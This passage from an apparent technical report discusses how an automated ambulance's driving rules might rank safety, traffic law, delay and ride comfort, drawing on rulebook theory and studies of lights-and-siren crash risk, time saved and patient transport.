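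Fitting the order to each scenario raised agreement to 86.0% when any two groups below direct safety could swap places, and to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could. When the researchers redefined the rule on keeping to the correct side of the road so that only the centre of the car had to comply, the baseline order's agreement fell by two percentage points and the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons. An ambulance ordering could also go wrong if one rule is badly scored, even if every rule is in the right place.

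In the red-light example, the ambulance with reordered rules compares safety first, then delay, then time on red. It stops and then crosses, as it did under the exemption. The two approaches differ when both safe crossings have a delay of 10 seconds. The crossings then tie on safety and delay, but time on red still counts as a breach, so the ambulance takes the crossing with 4 seconds on red rather than the one with 9.

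This makes little difference, though, because exact ties are very unlikely when scores are continuous, as Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. The reordered ambulance would choose the longer spell on red if it saved a tenth of a second. Without some way to make ties more common, reordering behaves almost exactly like an exemption.

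### A shared base with two refinements

Censi and colleagues, who introduced rulebooks, noticed that the traffic regulations of different states and countries have much in common. They proposed writing a base rulebook once and then adding local rules and priorities to it. They do not discuss ambulances, but the same method works for ambulances and civilian vehicles.

Let the base rank safety above both law and progress, and leave law and progress unranked against each other. Under the definition of a rulebook, a worse score on one rule is acceptable only if a better score on a higher rule makes up for it. It follows that path *x* beats path *y* under this base in exactly two cases:

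- *x* has a better safety score than *y*, whatever the other scores are.
- *x* and *y* tie on safety, and *x* is no worse on law, no worse on progress, and better on at least one of them.

Safety ranks above both law and progress, so a better safety score makes up for a worse score on either one or both. If two paths tie on safety, no higher rule can make up for a worse score on law or progress.

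In the example, waiting ranks above crossing at speed, and so does stopping before crossing. The base does not rank waiting against stopping before crossing, because waiting is better on law but worse on progress.

Ranking law above progress turns this base into the civilian order, and ranking progress above law turns it into the ambulance order. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a ranking in this way never overturns a strict preference. Suppose path *x* beats path *y* under the base. Then for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher rule on which it does better. Adding a ranking changes no scores and keeps the higher rule higher, so *x* is still at least as good as *y*. It is still strictly better, because two paths are equal only if they have the same score on every rule, and *x* and *y* differ on at least one.

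Both orders therefore refine the base and keep everything it guarantees. Neither vehicle will choose a path if one with a better safety score is available. Neither will cross on red for no gain, because when two paths are equally safe and quick, both vehicles take the one with less time on red. Someone checking the rules could establish these properties once, in the base, rather than for each type of vehicle.

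But neither order refines the other. The path that waits scores 0 on safety, 0 on law and 40 on delay, while the path that stops and then crosses scores 0, 4 and 10. The civilian order strictly prefers waiting, but the ambulance order strictly prefers crossing. A refinement has to keep every strict preference of the original rulebook, so neither order can be made by adding detail to the other. A developer who adapts a finished taxi rulebook for an ambulance has to undo one of its priorities and recheck any guarantee that relied on it, which starting from the base avoids.

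An exemption from the red-light rule is also not a refinement of the base ordering, because it loses one of the base's strict preferences. If two safe crossings have equal delays, but one spends 4 seconds on red and the other 9, the base ordering strictly prefers the one with 4 seconds. With the red-light rule off, the two crossings rank equally.

Censi and colleagues tested two opposite refinements on nuTonomy's planning software. The car had to pass a stationary vehicle, and the base did not rank lane keeping against clearance. The planner kept the car in its lane and passed close to the obstacle when lane keeping ranked higher, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher. The ambulance case has the same structure, with law and progress in place of lane keeping and clearance.

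A base for real ambulances would need more detail, because exemptions lift only some traffic rules. The British rule on stopping at level crossings, for example, should rank above progress in the base, so that every vehicle inherits that ranking. Only the rules that an exemption can lift should stay unranked against progress. Sorting the rules would take some work, since Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen groups, compared with about 15 rules in nuTonomy's software.

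The base ordering is not enough to control a vehicle because it leaves some choices open. How often it does so depends on which rules it leaves unranked. Helou and colleagues tested a hand-written rulebook of 14 rules with only four unranked pairs, and it could not compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs of drives, or about 7%. A vehicle on the road therefore needs a complete refinement of the base loaded at all times. An ambulance would carry both the civilian and the emergency refinements and switch between them as it enters and leaves emergency mode.

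### Running a red light to save one second

If the light in the example is about to turn green, waiting takes 11 seconds instead of 40. Stopping and then crossing still takes 10 seconds, 4 of them on red. The two paths tie on safety, so an ambulance that ranks progress above law runs the red light to save one second. An ambulance with the red-light rule switched off does the same. This might be unlawful under Britain's test of need.

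Xiao and colleagues found the same oversensitivity in their test of finished drives. A drive fails if there is even a slightly better alternative, which they say could make the failure rate undesirably high. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" that sends such drives for further investigation. That is reasonable for reviewing finished drives, but a moving ambulance has to choose a path without waiting for an investigation.

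A better remedy is to count only delay beyond some allowance, say 15 seconds. The progress score is then the larger of zero and the delay minus 15 seconds.

| Path | Safety shortfall (s) | Delay beyond 15 s | Time on red (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, 40 s delay | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Wait, 11 s delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, then cross, 10 s delay | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the wait is 40 seconds, crossing has the better progress score, 0 against 25, so the ambulance crosses. If the wait is 11 seconds, the two paths tie on progress, so time on red decides and the ambulance waits. The allowance also fixes the weakness of plain reordering. Many paths now tie at zero on progress, so the red-light rule regularly affects the choice, and the ambulance keeps its time on red short whenever it can do so within the allowance.

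Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, used a similar idea for ordinary vehicles. In their example, an automated vehicle is stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture, and a continuous line forbids overtaking. The software includes a "driver emotion" setting that changes from relaxed to nervous after a waiting time. The vehicle may cross the line only if the setting is nervous and the other lane is clear. They tested the reasoning on symbolic descriptions of traffic and left it to psychologists to determine how long the wait should be.

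It may seem simpler to treat two delays as equal whenever they are close, say within 5 seconds of each other, and let the law decide between them. This fails because it breaks transitivity, the requirement that if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, then *x* beats *z*. Take three equally safe paths:

| Path | Delay (s) | Time on red (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

Paths A and B are within 5 seconds of each other, so they are ranked by legality, and B beats A. B and C are also within 5 seconds, so C beats B. But A and C are 8 seconds apart, so they are ranked by progress, and A beats C. Every path loses to another, so the ambulance has no best choice. Its choice would depend on the order in which the software compared the paths, and might change each time it replanned.

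The 15-second allowance avoids this because it scores each path independently of the alternatives, and ranking paths by score cannot produce a cycle. Censi and colleagues prove that comparisons under any rulebook are transitive as long as each rule gives every path a fixed score.

The ambulance order needs plain delay as its last rule to remain a refinement of the base. Without that rule, delays of 3 and 14 seconds rank equally because both fall within the 15-second allowance. The ambulance might then drive more slowly than necessary on an empty road, although the base prefers the quicker of two otherwise identical paths. The full order is safety, delay beyond 15 seconds, law, and plain delay. Censi and colleagues warn that inserting a new rule above existing ones can reverse settled preferences. That cannot happen here, because a path with less delay never has more delay beyond the allowance.

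The allowance still has two problems. If the ambulance would lose 16 seconds by waiting and 15 by crossing, it runs the red light to save one second, and it does the same at 41 and 40. The outcome also depends on whether the allowance applies to each junction or to the whole journey. If it applies to each junction, ten delays of 14 seconds would add more than two minutes to the trip without ever raising the score. If it applies to the whole journey, a junction or two would use it up, and the ambulance would then go back to running red lights to save a second.

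Allowances also matter to the planning software. The planner that Xiao and colleagues describe first looks for a path that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked rule, then the next one up by itself, then those two together, and so on up the order. This works well for the ambulance with a 15-second allowance. No path obeys every rule, so the planner relaxes the red-light rule and has the ambulance stop and then cross, which fits within the allowance. Without the allowance, the progress rule permits no delay, so relaxing the red-light rule is not enough, because crossing safely delays the ambulance by 10 seconds. The planner then relaxes the progress rule by itself, finds that waiting 40 seconds obeys every other rule, and stops searching. The ambulance waits, even though its ordering ranks crossing above waiting. Xiao and colleagues did not apply their planner to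 rules about arrival time, so this example extends their method and is not a failure they reported. But it shows that a correct ordering can still produce the wrong behavior if the planner only approximates it.

### Weighted sums

The main alternative to a strict ranking is a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation score by a weight and adds up the results. The system then chooses the path with the lowest total. This method is common. Chang and colleagues list several well-known driving benchmarks, including nuPlan and CommonRoad, that combine collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort into a single score.

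For the red light, suppose the system adds 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 2 for each second on red and 50 for each second of safety shortfall, then picks the option with the lowest total. Waiting totals 40 points, stopping and then crossing totals 18, and crossing at speed totals 107, so the ambulance stops and then crosses. If the light is about to change, waiting totals only 11 points and the ambulance waits. A 4-second breach adds 8 points, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 8 seconds. This scoring avoids the one-second problem without any allowance, even at longer delays, because the ambulance would also wait 41 seconds rather than cross with a delay of 40.

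A civilian car could use the same sum but give the law more weight. If each second on red adds 20 penalty points, stopping and crossing totals 90 points and waiting totals 40, so the car waits.

The drawback is that a long enough delay can outweigh any breach. If the light were stuck on red for 100 seconds, the civilian car would cross. If the ambulance could only wait two minutes or cross at speed, it would cross at speed, because crossing scores 107 points, less than the 120 for waiting. Raising the weight on safety makes this rarer, but a long enough delay can still outweigh any fixed weight.

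Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if each rule is scored only as kept or broken. Chang and colleagues use such a scheme to grade failures, giving each rule twice the weight of the one ranked below it. With safety, law and progress in strict order, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so a safety breach outweighs breaches of both other rules together. This works only because the scheme ignores how large each breach is. If breaches are measured in seconds, no set of weights can match the strict ranking in every case, because a long enough delay will always outweigh a short enough breach of a higher rule.

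The data on human judgement do not show which approach is better. Logistic regression, which amounts to a weighted sum with weights learned from the data, agreed with people on 79.1% of pairs. Chang and colleagues' strict baseline order agreed on 80.9% without learning from the data. The 1.8-point gap is no larger than the spread in either result, and the two methods used different sets of rules. The comparison also left out delay and red lights, where the two approaches differ most for an ambulance.

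An ordering can combine strict ranks with weighted trade-offs. Censi and colleagues prove that it is safe to merge rules of equal rank into a single weighted sum, provided every weight is positive. An ambulance could therefore rank safety strictly first and then minimise delay plus twice the time on red. In the example, it would cross on red if the wait were 40 seconds but not if it were 11. It would never reduce its safety margin to save time. That may be too strict in practice, since almost any extra speed adds some risk. The civilian car could keep its strict order, with law above progress, and so would never cross on red to save time. Both orderings would still be refinements of the same base.

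This combination looks like the strongest of the designs. It keeps the guarantees of the shared base and avoids the abrupt cutoff of a 15-second allowance. A monitor like the one Sartor and colleagues built could run alongside it and record every breach for later review. The combination's drawback is that each traffic rule an ambulance may break needs an exchange rate against delay, and dozens of such rules would leave dozens of rates to justify. An allowance is cruder but easier to write into a service's policy or explain to a court. Both the allowance and the exchange rates depend on how much a saved second is worth to the patient and how much danger the crossing adds, and those have to come from medical and crash data.

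## How much time does emergency driving save, and how many crashes does it cause?

Driving with lights and siren usually saves one to three minutes. American ambulances that use them have about 50% more crashes on the way to the patient than those that don't, and nearly three times as many on the way to hospital. Crashes are rare, and so are patients for whom two minutes matter, so the value of using lights and siren depends mostly on how urgently the patient needs care. All of this evidence comes from human drivers, but engineers have little other evidence for deciding how much delay to allow, or how much delay to treat as equal to a given time on red.

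### Crashes with and without the siren

In the largest study, *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*, Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2018) used a US national database with 20.5 million ambulance runs to emergency calls in 2016. The database records what delayed each run, so they counted the runs that a crash delayed. They compared runs with and without lights and siren, adjusting for the agency's size, type and usual siren use, and for location and time of day.

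| | Response leg | Transport leg |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with lights and siren | 77% | 23% |
| Crashes per 100,000 runs without them | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Crashes per 100,000 runs with them | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |

For events this rare, an odds ratio of 1.5 means about 50% more crashes than on comparable runs without the siren.

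The result for the response leg is uncertain. The raw difference is less than one crash per 100,000 runs, and the association disappeared among the agencies that used the siren most. On the transport leg, the association held in every group of agencies, whether Watanabe and colleagues sorted them by size or by siren use. One agency reported a suspiciously large number of transport crashes, but leaving it out lowered the odds ratio only to 2.7.

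Watanabe and colleagues can only guess why the siren adds more risk with a patient on board. On the way to a call, two people usually sit in front and share watching traffic and using the radio, while the driver is usually alone in front when transporting a patient. Patients transported with the siren on may also be sicker, which could lead the driver to go faster or be distracted by the treatment in the back. An ADS would not be distracted, but if the cause is speed, an ADS set to drive faster would have the same problem.

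German figures are worse but very old. A handbook on emergency driving published by Boorberg reports a federal study with data from 1991 and 1992, in which driving with blue lights or siren carried four times the usual risk of a fatal crash and eight times the usual risk of one with serious injuries. The study estimated 3,500 crashes a year in western Germany, 14 of them fatal, and one fatal crash per 272,000 runs. That implies roughly one crash of any kind per 1,100 runs. This is over five times the American rate for siren transports, probably because the German count includes minor bumps that delayed nobody. The handbook calls the data out of date and urges the government to repeat the study. The same ratios still appear in newer work, including *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving* (Prohn and Herbig, 2023).

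According to the handbook, about two thirds of German emergency-mode crashes happen on the response leg. American ambulances also had more siren crashes on the response leg (793, against 545 on the transport leg). The transport leg is riskier per run, but the response leg has more crashes because ambulances use the siren much more often on it.

Japan's recorded ambulance crash rate is much lower. In *Driving Ambulances Safely*, Norii, Nakao and colleagues (2023) found 486 ambulance crashes with injury or death in 59.2 million dispatches from 2009 to 2018, or 0.82 per 100,000. Only two were fatal. The American count includes crashes without injuries, so the real gap is smaller than these rates suggest. But Japanese ambulances routinely use lights and siren both to the scene and to the hospital, even for minor cases, and only 142 of the 486 crashes happened in emergency operation. Most of the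 others presumably happened on the way back to the station. Driving with lights and siren therefore doesn't seem to be several times as dangerous as driving without them in every country. Japan's low speed limits for ambulances are a plausible reason, although Norii and colleagues did not establish the cause. A speed cap would also be one of the easiest rules to give an automated ambulance.

### Junctions and the wake effect

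Emergency-mode crashes cluster at junctions. In Japan, 72.5% of them happened there, compared with 58.1% of other ambulance crashes. The siren may give other drivers very little warning. *Following the Science* (Kupas, Patterson and Bryson, 2017), a set of slides for American ambulance services, lists the range of an electronic siren as 33 feet on a straight road and 14 feet at a crossroads, for a car at 55 mph with its windows closed and radio on. At that speed, a car covers 33 feet in less than half a second. Emergency drivers can also fail to hear each other. *Online Newspaper Reports on Ambulance Accidents in Austria, Germany, and Switzerland* describes a police car and an ambulance that collided at a junction for this reason on their way to the same accident.

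Prohn and Herbig measured how often emergency drivers face situations that could lead to a crash. They analysed 1,125 minutes of video from 71 German drivers on their way to emergencies and found a "potentially critical" situation every 33 seconds. The term covers any moment that demands extra attention, including a lawful and careful crossing on red. More than half of the situations concerned right of way, and red lights made up 39% of those. Traffic obstructed the ambulance in only about 2% of the right-of-way situations. Drivers the researchers rated as defensive had a critical situation every 50 seconds, while those rated as rapid had one every 28.5 seconds. That difference is weak evidence about the effect of driving style, because the raters judged each driver's style after watching the whole video, including the critical situations.

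Crash records also omit wake-effect crashes, which an ambulance causes without being involved, as when a driver brakes hard at the sound of the siren and is hit from behind. Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations*, cite a 1997 survey that estimated about four such crashes for every one that involves an emergency vehicle. Wham, Nicke and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke*, give a ratio of about five to one. Both numbers are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, most of the harm is missing from ambulances' own crash records. A safety rule that measures only the ambulance's distance to other vehicles would miss it too. The British red-light rule would catch some of it, because it tests whether other drivers have to brake.

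Another weakness of comparing runs with and without the siren is that the runs also differ in other ways. Watanabe and colleagues could adjust for some of these differences using the American database, but not for weather, traffic or distance. They measured crashes per run, so if siren runs tend to be shorter, their ratios understate the added risk per mile.

### Minutes saved

The fairest way to measure the time saved is to drive the same route at the same hour with and without the siren. *Lights and Sirens Use by EMS* (2017), Douglas Kupas's review for the US highway safety agency, lists 24 works on time saved. The 2022 joint statement, with Kupas as lead author, summarizes more than a dozen studies, whose average savings range from 42 seconds to 3.8 minutes. Watanabe and colleagues put the usual saving at one to three minutes.

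Newer data fall in the same range. Wham and colleagues studied 3,161 stroke patients whom 70 American ambulance agencies took to 30 hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The drive took 8.9 minutes on average with lights and siren and 11.6 minutes without, a difference of 2.7 minutes. The study did not match routes, so some of the difference could come from distance.

These savings combine the time gained by crossing on red, speeding, overtaking and having other drivers move aside. An ambulance that stops at every red light before crossing would keep some of the saving, but the totals don't show how much.

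### Patients who benefit from the time saved

Ambulances used lights and siren on 86% of nearly six million American emergency calls in 2018, but crews performed a potentially life-saving intervention on only 6.9% of all the calls. The intervention rate was 45% for cardiac arrests and 37% for diabetic problems. Clay Smith, who summarised the research for JournalFeed, points out that the definition was generous. It included 42 interventions, among them alerting a hospital to a stroke or heart attack.

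The 6.9% is therefore probably higher than the share of patients for whom the siren made a difference. A diabetic patient may badly need glucose but do just as well if it arrives two minutes later. But a count of crew interventions could miss patients who need an operation that crews can't perform, if nobody alerted the hospital. Smith also reports that interventions became less common as response times increased, which suggests that faster arrival did not prevent the need for them. This is hard to interpret because dispatchers probably send the nearest ambulance, and send it fastest, to the patients who seem sickest.

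Watanabe and colleagues list the conditions for which earlier researchers thought lights and siren might help: cardiac arrest, a blocked airway, failing breathing, severe trauma, uncontrolled bleeding and true obstetric emergencies. They add that time outside hospital may also be critical for strokes and some heart attacks. Even in these cases, there is less evidence that the siren improves outcomes. *Knowledge and Beliefs of EMS Providers toward Lights and Siren Transportation* mentions that patients with penetrating injuries, such as stab wounds, benefit slightly from less time in the field, but describes the rest of the research on clinical benefit as negative.

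Stroke is a good test because it needs urgent treatment, most of which is available only in hospital. In the study by Wham and colleagues, patients who arrived with lights and siren had a brain scan about 10 minutes after reaching the hospital, compared with 20 minutes for the others. But they did not receive clot-dissolving drugs significantly sooner after arrival (45 minutes against 48) or have the clot removed sooner (104 against 101). After adjustment for stroke severity, their condition at discharge was no better.

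The time saved on the road may still have helped patients, since the hospital times start at arrival and don't include it. Wham and colleagues cite an estimate that each minute saved before clot removal gives the patient another week of independent life. By that estimate, 2.7 minutes would add almost three weeks, though only about 6% of the patients had the procedure. The adjusted odds of going home, rather than dying or entering a hospice, were 1.27 times as high with the siren, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval (0.83 to 1.93) that includes both some harm and a large benefit.

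The faster scans may have had little to do with driving. Crews who used the siren had also called ahead more often (73% versus 32%). Calling ahead, which adds no crash risk, was associated with a 31% shorter wait for a scan, even after adjustment for siren use.

### Programmes to reduce siren use

American professional bodies now want much less driving with lights and siren. In their slides, Kupas, Patterson and Bryson describe the siren as a medical intervention to be used only when there is a reason for it. They propose benchmarks of using lights and siren on under 50% of responses and under 5% of transports, compared with actual rates of 76.5% and 22.7% at the time. The response rate had not changed between 2010 and 2015, but the transport rate had fallen.

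More than a dozen organisations back the 2022 joint statement, including the main American associations of ambulance services, emergency physicians and fire chiefs. It advises using lights and siren only when the time saved is likely to matter to the patient's outcome, and never on the way back to the station. It also recommends that dispatchers sort calls by urgency under a doctor's supervision, and that cities stop holding ambulance services to the same response time for every call. The response-time recommendation addresses a cause of overuse unrelated to patients, since the 2017 slides list eight-minute contract deadlines among the reasons services give for using the siren.

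Some agencies have gone well beyond the benchmark, cutting siren use to between 20% and 33% of responses to medical calls with no discernible harm to patients, according to Kupas and colleagues. This is encouraging but not strong evidence of safety. If sirens had been saving one life in every 10,000 of the calls where they were dropped, an agency that stopped using them on 20,000 calls a year would have two more deaths a year, too few to detect among ordinary yearly variation.

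Efforts to reduce siren use continued after the statement. In the American Ambulance Association's *Enhancing EMS Safety* (2024), which covers a national programme with this aim, a crew member recalls being hit from behind and pushed across the road while responding to a crash that had caused no serious injuries. The crew member believes this would not have happened without the lights and siren. *The impact of using time critical intervention‐based dispatch thresholds* (Jarvis, Johns and colleagues, 2024) examines a more systematic approach, which bases the decision to use the siren on how often a type of call needs a time-critical intervention. An automated ambulance could use the same kind of threshold to decide whether to enter emergency mode.

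The crew has already examined the patient before transport, so the test can be more specific for this leg. In the Swiss study *Lights and Siren Transport and the Need for Hospital Intervention*, Bertholet, Pasquier and colleagues (2020) counted a siren transport as unnecessary if no time-critical hospital procedure followed within 15 minutes of arrival.

### A break-even calculation

How many patients have to benefit before the siren saves more lives than it costs? The calculation below compares 100,000 runs with lights and siren to 100,000 without, separately for each leg. It counts only deaths and uses five inputs:

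- Extra ambulance crashes: applying the adjusted ratios to the rates without the siren gives 2.3 extra crashes on the response leg (6.9 against 4.6) and 13.3 on the transport leg (20.3 against 7.0).
- Wake crashes: four for each ambulance crash, so the total is five times as high.
- Deaths per crash: two per 100 crashes, including wake crashes.
- Time saved: two minutes.
- Survival gain: one percentage point per minute, for patients whose survival depends on time at all.

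The death rate is a rough estimate. *Ambulance Crash Characteristics in the US Defined by the Popular Press* (Sanddal, Sanddal and colleagues, 2010) cites an average of 27 fatal ambulance crashes a year in federal data and reports 46 and 33 a year from press reports. The 2016 database contains 2,539 crashes, which suggests that between one and two in 100 are fatal, though the years do not match and the database misses some crashes. The survival gain of two percentage points per time-critical patient is purely an assumption. It means that one extra person survives for every 50 such patients who get the faster drive.

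Emergency driving saves as many lives as it takes when the share of patients who benefit from faster arrival is *c*(1 + *w*)*d* / (*tg*), where *c* is the number of extra ambulance crashes per run, *w* is the number of wake crashes per ambulance crash, *d* is the deaths per crash, *t* is the minutes saved, and *g* is the survival gain per minute for those patients.

| Per 100,000 runs | Response leg | Transport leg |
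|---|---|---|
| Extra ambulance crashes | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Extra crashes including wake crashes | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| Extra deaths | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| Time-critical patients needed to break even | 12 | 67 |

These thresholds are low. If 1% of patients were time-critical, the siren would save 20 lives per 100,000 runs on either leg, far more than the crashes would take. The old German data, with one fatal crash per 272,000 runs at four times the usual risk, imply about 0.28 extra fatal crashes per 100,000 runs, not counting wake crashes. That is close to the 0.27 deaths that the American inputs give for the transport leg on the same basis.

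This is an average over all patients, so it is consistent with the professional bodies' advice, which is about patients who can do without the siren. If a dispatcher can tell that a caller has a broken wrist, the siren has no benefit on that call, and even a tiny crash risk is too much, however much the siren helps on cardiac arrest calls.

The next table changes the inputs to see how much each one matters.

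| Time-critical patients needed per 100,000 runs | Response leg | Transport leg |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 12 | 67 |
| No wake crashes | 2 | 13 |
| 42 seconds saved instead of two minutes | 33 | 190 |
| Ten deaths per 100 crashes instead of two | 58 | 333 |
| Survival gain of 0.1 points per minute instead of one | 115 | 665 |
| The last three changes together | 1,643 | 9,500 |

Even with the pessimistic inputs in the last row, the break-even share of time-critical patients is only 1.6% on the response leg. On the transport leg it is 9.5%, which is more than the 6.9% of calls with any potentially life-saving intervention, so under those inputs, using the siren on every transport would probably kill more people than it saved. Counting injuries would raise all the thresholds. Kupas and colleagues cite 1,579 ambulance crash injuries in 2009, which is dozens for every fatal crash.

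The result depends most on the share of patients who are time-critical, which varies from close to zero for broken wrists to close to 100% for cardiac arrests. With the original inputs, 100,000 siren responses to cardiac arrests would save 2,000 lives and cause less than one death in crashes. No plausible change to the crash figures would reverse the result for either condition. For conditions in between, such as stroke, the result depends on the survival gain per minute, which is also the input with the weakest evidence.

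An automated ambulance's use of emergency mode should therefore depend on the type of call and be reassessed before the transport leg. Watanabe and colleagues think services use the siren on so many responses because callers' reports leave dispatchers uncertain. With thresholds as low as 12 in 100,000, some caution about switching it off is reasonable. By the transport leg, the crew knows far more about the patient, and the siren adds nearly six times as many crashes per run as on the response leg, so the case for using it has to be stronger.

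An ADS would change several of these inputs. The Boorberg handbook includes an estimate that emergency drivers' own errors cause 60% of crashes on German emergency runs, while other road users' errors cause 30%. An ADS might avoid many of the drivers' errors, though it could also make errors that a human driver would not. It would have less control over other road users, who would still brake suddenly, speed up or pull into its path when they heard the siren. It might save less than two minutes if it kept wider margins than human drivers do.

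The calculation can support a decision about when to enter emergency mode, but it cannot determine how a particular rule should trade time saved against crashes. For a rule about red lights, a developer would need to know how much of the two minutes saved and how many of the extra crashes come from crossing on red.

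## Where do comfort and courtesy rank when a patient is on board?

Saving a minute or two also makes the ride rougher, and crash figures leave out the harm this can do inside the ambulance. A driver in a hurry brakes later, corners harder and takes speed bumps faster. Comfort can rank last on the response leg, when the ambulance carries only crew, who can sit down and belt up. On the transport leg, a rough ride can spoil treatment, knock over a standing paramedic and possibly injure the patient, so some of what counts as comfort in a civilian car belongs under safety in an ambulance.

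Human drivers already seem to drive more gently with a patient on board. Partridge, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Using a novel smartphone app to track noise and vibration exposure*, fixed smartphones to the incubator trolleys of a newborn-transfer service in the English Midlands and recorded 1,487 journeys. Vibration exceeded 0.5 m/s², the action level in an international standard for adults, for 15.2% of the time with a baby on board and 22.4% without one. The service used the same few ambulances throughout, so the difference probably arose because drivers took more care with a baby in the back. They had time to, since crews used lights or siren on only 4% of the journeys.

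### Newborns and spinal injuries

*Physiological Impact of Environmental Stressors During Neonatal Transport* (Damra, Elmahdi and Bushara, 2026), a review of ten studies, reports that extremely premature babies who travel between hospitals have severe bleeding in the brain more often than those who do not. Nobody has shown that vibration causes the bleeding, because babies who need a transfer may be sicker to begin with. The review includes more direct signs of an effect from a study of 109 Hungarian newborns on ventilators. Intense vibration made the pattern of pressure and volume in their breathing less regular, though it did not significantly change the main ventilator readings.

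No vibration limit exists for newborns, so researchers use the adult one, and their results depend on how they apply it. Blaxter and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal head and torso vibration exposure during inter-hospital transfer*, recorded 12 journeys with babies and 23 with a manikin. They averaged each baby's exposure over an eight-hour working day, as adult rules do. Every journey reached at least 20% of the adult action value, and two exceeded 70%. Partridge and colleagues compared the average level during the journey directly with the action value of 0.5 m/s². This is much stricter, because an hour at exactly that level comes to only about 35% of the action value when averaged over eight hours (0.5 × √(1/8) ≈ 0.18).

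An automated ambulance would need a rule based on either the level of vibration or the total over the journey. A rule on the level penalises every rough stretch, while a rule on the total also penalises a long journey and may favour the quicker route. The sensor also has to be in the right place. Damra and colleagues report that the mattresses in Blaxter's study amplified vibration at the head and torso to as much as four times its strength at the incubator frame.

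Driving more slowly is not a reliable way to reduce vibration. Partridge and colleagues found no correlation between speed and vibration, and the worst vibration occurred mostly at low speeds. Road surface made a clearer difference. On one main road, vibration averaged 0.452 m/s² on concrete and 0.398 m/s² on asphalt at similar speeds. A speed cap would therefore be a poor substitute for a rule that scores vibration directly.

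For spinal injuries, the equipment may matter as much as the driving. In *Effects of Spinal Immobilization and Spinal Motion Restriction on Head-Neck Kinematics*, Thézard, McDonald and colleagues (2019) put 18 healthy volunteers through set manoeuvres in seven ambulances. The volunteers' heads moved by 7.2 to 22.6 degrees relative to their chests, depending on the manoeuvre and the speed. In *Transport von schwer verletzten Traumapatienten im Rettungswagen mit und ohne starre Halsorthese*, Kieninger, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found average neck movements of only one to three degrees on a course with bends, bumps and kerbs. Their ambulance had air suspension, and a vacuum mattress held the volunteer's head. But they tested only one volunteer, who was awake and may have tensed her neck, which an unconscious patient could not do. They point out that nobody has published how much movement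 would damage the spinal cord of someone with a neck injury.

### Treatment in a moving ambulance

The evidence is stronger for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which a crew member compresses the patient's chest about twice a second. *A Comparison of Chest Compression Quality Delivered During On-Scene and Ground Transport* reports that in real cardiac arrests, a median of 75.7% of compressions had the correct depth at the scene but only 14.0% did during transport. Some of that drop could come from tiredness rather than the ride.

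CPR is harder in a moving ambulance even when the driver is gentle. In *Resuscitation on the go*, Maben, Ravindra and colleagues (2026) had 30 students and emergency staff in India perform CPR on a manikin, first in a hospital and then in an ambulance travelling at 30–40 km/h. The driver avoided sudden braking and limited sharp turns. The median score for compression quality was 90 out of 100 in the hospital and 71 in the ambulance. Nearly all the compressions in the ambulance were still deep enough, but only 65% had the right rhythm, compared with 89% in the hospital. The participants also worked for longer in the ambulance, which may explain part of the difference. They described falling forward onto the manikin, and one hit her head twice.

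*Driving the ambulance*, a review of research on ambulance driving, links poorer CPR to speeding, turning and crossing speed bumps. It adds that careless driving or a winding road can make patients nauseous, which increases the risk that they inhale vomit. Comfort is therefore partly a safety matter for those patients too.

Equipment can loosen the limits that CPR places on driving. In the manikin trials described in *A Stabilization Device That Promotes the Efficiency of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, 86.4% of compressions were effective in a parked ambulance and 60.9% in a moving one. An improved device that steadied the rescuer raised the share in a moving ambulance to 86.6%. A machine can also do the compressions, and in the pig experiment described in *LUCAS Versus Manual Chest Compression During Ambulance Transport*, the vehicle's movement did not affect the machine. An ambulance whose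 crew does CPR by hand therefore needs a stricter rule on ride smoothness than one that carries such a machine.

Hard driving is also dangerous for the crew. About 2,000 American emergency medical workers a year went to hospital after vehicle incidents between 2010 and 2014, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Almost two-thirds of such incidents were collisions with another vehicle, but CDC also counts sudden stops and swerving among the causes. Most crew members do not wear a seat belt while treating a patient. *When Ambulances Crash*, from the US highway safety agency NHTSA, found that 91.9% of the 37 clinicians in the patient compartment in the serious crashes it covered were unrestrained. Only 3% of the American staff in *Ambulance Design Survey 2011* wore restraints most of the time while treating patients, compared with 36% when not treating anyone.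 They said belts made it hard to reach the patient and the equipment.

Braking that is merely unpleasant for a belted passenger can injure a paramedic who is standing. An automated driving system would need to detect whether anyone is out of their seat. Because it plans its path in advance, it could also warn the crew a few seconds before a turn or speed bump, which a busy human driver may not manage.

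### A clinical limit on the ride

These findings suggest splitting comfort into two rules. The first, a ride limit, counts the seconds during which braking, cornering or vibration exceeds a threshold suited to the patient and the crew's task. The second, ordinary comfort, covers roughness below that threshold and can stay near the bottom of the priority order.

The ride limit is a safety rule, but it should rank below avoiding collisions, because the ambulance must brake hard for a child in the road even if a paramedic falls. It should also rank below the traffic rules that ambulances are never exempt from. Otherwise, the ambulance might run the red lights at a level crossing to avoid jolting the patient.

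Whether the ride limit should outrank progress depends on the diagnosis. Suppose an ambulance can take the faster route through the town centre or the smoother ring road. The scores in this example are invented, and a bleeding patient has a much higher threshold for a rough ride than a baby.

| Route | Delay (s) | Seconds over the limit, premature baby | Seconds over the limit, bleeding patient |
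|---|---|---|---|
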